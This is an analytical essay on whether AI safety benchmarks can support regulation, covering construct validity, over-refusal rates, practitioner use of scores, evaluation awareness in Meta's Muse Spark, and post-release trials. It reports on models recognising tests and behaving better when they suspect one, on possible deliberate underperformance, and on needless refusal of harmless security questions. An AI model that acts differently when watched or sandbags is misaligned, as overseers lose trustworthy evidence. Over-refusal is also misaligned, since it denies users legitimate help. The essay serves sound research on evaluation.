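Even if further checks confirm the 81%, it measures only how often the model gave answers that the test counts as safe. A model that refused every request would score 100% but be useless. Extra protections can make a model refuse more harmless requests. In its faster mode, Meta's assistant refused 30.3% of harmless questions about computer security, compared with 11.0% for Muse Spark without the extra protections. A rule that demands safe answers should therefore also limit unnecessary refusals.

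A percentage also doesn't show how severe the failures are. Two models can each give 76 unsafe answers out of 400, but one may be rude to users while the other explains how to make a nerve agent. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% score safety as pass or fail, regardless of severity. A regulator could set separate limits for the worst kinds of answer.

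These are failures of construct validity, which depends on what the score is supposed to mean. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well researchers establish it. For the study, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a language model benchmark. The papers came from six leading AI conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024.

About 78% of the papers defined what they wanted to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions covered disputed concepts, such as "harmlessness". Of all the papers, 53.4% gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or margins of error to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

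The choice of questions can mislead in less obvious ways. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses problems from the AIME contest, in which students can't use calculators. The problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will handle large numbers. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school arithmetic, but they want more evidence before anyone treats it as a test of logical reasoning in general.

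The review probably describes academic habits better than it describes the tests a regulator would use, because it leaves out most tests that companies and government bodies wrote for themselves. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The 53.4% also counts every paper that made a case for its benchmark, however weak the case was.

If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in much the same order, and a benchmark for something else should rank them differently. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often ranked models quite differently. The ranking on one measure from BBQ, a test of social bias, was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. That measure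 is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

Weak agreement between two bias tests doesn't prove that either is bad, because they may define bias in different but reasonable ways. But if a law required a "recognized bias test" and let developers choose which one, a company might be able to pick a test it could pass by making its model better at reasoning.

### How practitioners use the scores

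People who choose models at work seem to treat scores with similar caution. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who worked on research, products or policy. A low score could keep a model from being used, but a high score did not guarantee its use. One research engineer described a very poor result as a "hammer blow" to a project. A product researcher said he got nervous when colleagues decided from a benchmark alone that something was "launchable".

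This asymmetry makes sense for tests of useful abilities and safe behavior. It should be reversed for tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score needs more support than a high one.

A policy researcher told Hardy and colleagues that comparing models is feasible, but that measuring a model's absolute risk is much harder. A student working on medical AI had found that multiple-choice results did not reflect what happened in a clinic. Many interviewees built their own tests or had people try the model.

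Only three of the 19 worked in policy, and the researchers found many participants through their own contacts, so the study can't show how common these views are. It also records only what people said they do, and a company under pressure to release a product may rely on a good score more than its staff admit.

### When the model recognizes a test

A model may recognize a hidden question as a test even if it hasn't seen the question before. Many safety tests share features such as an invented company, an easy opportunity to misbehave and a tidy moral dilemma. A model trained on text about AI testing can recognize these features in new scenarios.

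Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, found more evaluation awareness in Muse Spark than in any model it had tested before, even though it had kept the tests internal. According to Meta, the model often called scenarios "alignment tests", mentioned Apollo by name, and reasoned that it should behave well because it was in a safety evaluation.

Meta then had another language model search Muse Spark's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. The report's summary gives rates of 19.8% for samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% for samples from internal ones, but the detailed section gives 17.6% and 1.0%. The second pair is close to the averages of the rates in the report's table when each benchmark counts equally. Two versions of DeceptionBench, with rates near 36%, account for much of the public average, which would be about 9% without them.

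Meta suggests that the public and internal results may differ because the model read about the public tests during training, which would support keeping tests secret. It also suggests that the internal tests may have been more realistic. Its test of whether the model wrongly agrees with users drew partly on real conversations, and the model suspected a test in only 0.2% of them. But the internal tests also covered different subjects from the public ones, so the figures don't separate the effects of secrecy, realism and subject.

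Suspicion matters to a regulator only if it changes what the model does. For each test, Meta compared runs in which the model expressed suspicion with runs in which it did not. The table shows the three tests where the difference was statistically significant, as well as DeceptionBench, where suspicion was most common.

| Test and what it counts | Runs with suspicion | Result in those runs | Result in the others |
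|---|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench: correctly declining to answer | 8.5% | 82% | 57% |
| CharXiv without its images: invented answers | 7.0% | 14% | 32% |
| IHEval: following the right instruction | 6.8% | 87% | 82% |
| DeceptionBench: deceptive answers | 35.8% | 1% | 2% |

In all three significant cases, the model behaved better when it suspected a test. Meta rightly says that this doesn't prove the suspicion caused the better behavior. For example, a question that obviously can't be answered may look like a trick and also be easy to decline. Even if suspicion caused the whole difference on AbstentionBench, it would have raised the overall score by only about two points, because the model expressed suspicion in so few runs.

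That estimate covers only suspicion that the model wrote down. Meta calls its figures a lower bound because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. Another result in the same report shows that written reasoning can be incomplete. When Scale AI tested whether Muse Spark would choose harmful tools under pressure, the model's stated plans matched its actions only 55% of the time.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model afterwards whether it was being tested doesn't reveal whether it recognized the test while doing the task. The paper describes a model that researchers had trained to add optional labels called type hints to its Python code when it was being tested, but not in ordinary use. The labels are harmless, but they reveal that the model recognized a test even if its reasoning never mentions one. Researchers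 can check their detection methods on a model like this, but a regulator can't expect a commercial model to give such a clear sign.

Experiments that change a model's reasoning give better evidence about cause and effect, but their results conflict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarizes several. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted or removed thoughts about being tested in open models and found little effect on benchmark answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that such thoughts made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety test, and Schoen and colleagues that such thoughts made models less likely to act covertly. In another study, models trained on documents describing safety tests scored as safer without ever mentioning a test in their reasoning.

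The effect therefore seems to depend on the model and the test. A regulator can't apply a standard correction or assume that a model whose reasoning never mentions a test would behave the same way in use. But the regulator can make tests more like real use, and check afterwards whether the model behaves as it did in the test.

In tests for dangerous abilities, the worry is that a model might recognize the test and deliberately do badly. When Meta ran such tests on Muse Spark, the model almost never wrote that it suspected a test, and Meta found no good evidence that it did badly on purpose. Meta concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make deliberately poor results look believable, and that tests of behavior can't rule this out. These findings apply to the original Muse Spark, which Meta has since followed with a newer version, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*.

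### Oversight as inquiry

Some critics think these problems call for a different kind of oversight rather than better tests. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that any measure will become less reliable once companies compete on it. It compares AI testing to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars detected emissions tests and ran differently during them. The paper accepts that spoiled benchmarks must be replaced with better ones, but argues that this leaves regulators always catching up.

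They want regulators to keep asking whether their measures still work, and make three proposals:

- Engineers, independent researchers and affected users should regularly review what a system does and who is being harmed, instead of only checking whether it reached a target.
- Regulators should use several measures that limit one another. A hiring system, for example, might need separate results for accuracy, equal selection rates and stability across groups of applicants.
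- Every major test should expire unless someone shows that it still measures what it should. Warning signs include sudden saturation, leaked questions, and scores that rise without any improvement in real use.

The expiry date is a particularly good idea, and regulators could adopt it without giving up pass marks. An expiry date would have forced someone to defend SWE-bench Verified before companies had quoted it for another year. The case against testing is weaker. A model's parameters normally stay fixed during a test, but Gasser and colleagues write that models adapt while they are taking one, and that "nothing stands between evaluation and the model's adaptation to game it". Most adaptation happens later, when a developer uses the questions or scores to train the next version, and hidden questions can interrupt that. Measures also lose their value at different rates. The ranking of models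 on ImageNet, for example, survived years of use.

Inquiry is also hard to use when a regulator must decide just before a model's release, because nobody can observe who is being harmed by a model that nobody has used yet. Meta's tests indicated that Muse Spark without safeguards was likely to reach the company's "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons, so Meta added safeguards before the full release. A review of real-world harm might have revealed the same ability only after someone had used it.

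Another advantage of common tests is that they limit the regulator's discretion. If two companies' models face the same questions and the same pass mark, a company that fails can point to its rival's result and ask for an explanation. A review panel that weighs many kinds of evidence may decide more wisely, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether it treated both companies alike.

NASA launched the Hubble telescope in 1990 with a faulty mirror. The contractor had tested the mirror beforehand, but with badly calibrated instruments and no effective independent check. Gasser and colleagues use this case to argue for institutions that can recognize when their instruments are wrong. It is also a good argument for a second, independent test before launch.

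### Evaluation that continues after release

In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) would change when evaluation happens and what it compares. They open with a law school that nearly bought an AI product under a license forbidding any "test or review". They argue that benchmarks can't answer a buyer's main question, which is whether using the system makes things better than they would be without it. Answering that question requires a control group.

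One of their examples is a randomized trial of an AI tool that helped Colorado officials gather facts about claims for unemployment benefits. Reviewers liked the tool, and results improved on past performance. Its designers had also expected it to save time, but it did not do so compared with the control group. Neither a benchmark nor a survey of satisfied users would have revealed this.

Ho and colleagues think existing US law already gives federal agencies most of the authority they need. They propose more demanding evaluation as the stakes rise:

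1. Every AI project would report regular performance figures under the Government Performance and Results Act, a 1993 law that requires agencies to set goals and measure results.
2. Agencies would use purchasing rules to make suppliers monitor a system's quality for as long as it is in use, perhaps with an outside evaluator.
3. High-stakes systems would go through pilots or randomized trials, which a 2018 law on evidence in policymaking already encourages.

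Ho and colleagues acknowledge that these laws have worked poorly so far. Agencies learned to set goals they could easily meet. A US customs system that selects travelers and cargo for inspection was "over target" on every published measure, but none covered its accuracy or false alarms. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI uses that affected people's rights, yet its 2025 evaluation plan did not mention AI. Ho and colleagues reply that the laws are only a framework, and that clear outcomes, independent access and real penalties could prevent empty compliance. That is plausible, but it would be hard for agencies that have struggled to pay for evaluation.

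The laws also mainly cover what the government buys and uses, though the article's lessons are meant for private buyers too. For decisions about buying and using a system, a field trial is usually better evidence than a benchmark. It shows how the system works with real staff and real cases, and its results depend little on whether the model has memorized a test.

A trial is much worse than a targeted test at finding rare disasters. If a model gives someone seriously dangerous help in one conversation in a million, a trial of 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of missing it. A test that deliberately asks for dangerous help can find the problem in an afternoon, without putting the public at risk. Trials are also hard to compare, because two agencies will have different staff, cases and ways of working. A regulator judging several models before release needs at least some results from the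 same questions under the same conditions.

The two kinds of evidence can be used in sequence. Before the full release of Muse Spark, Meta gave early versions to a small share of users, but only after preliminary safety tests and with the model's chemical and biological safeguards on. A regulator could require the same order, using a hidden test to decide whether a limited trial may begin and the trial's results to decide whether more people should get the model.
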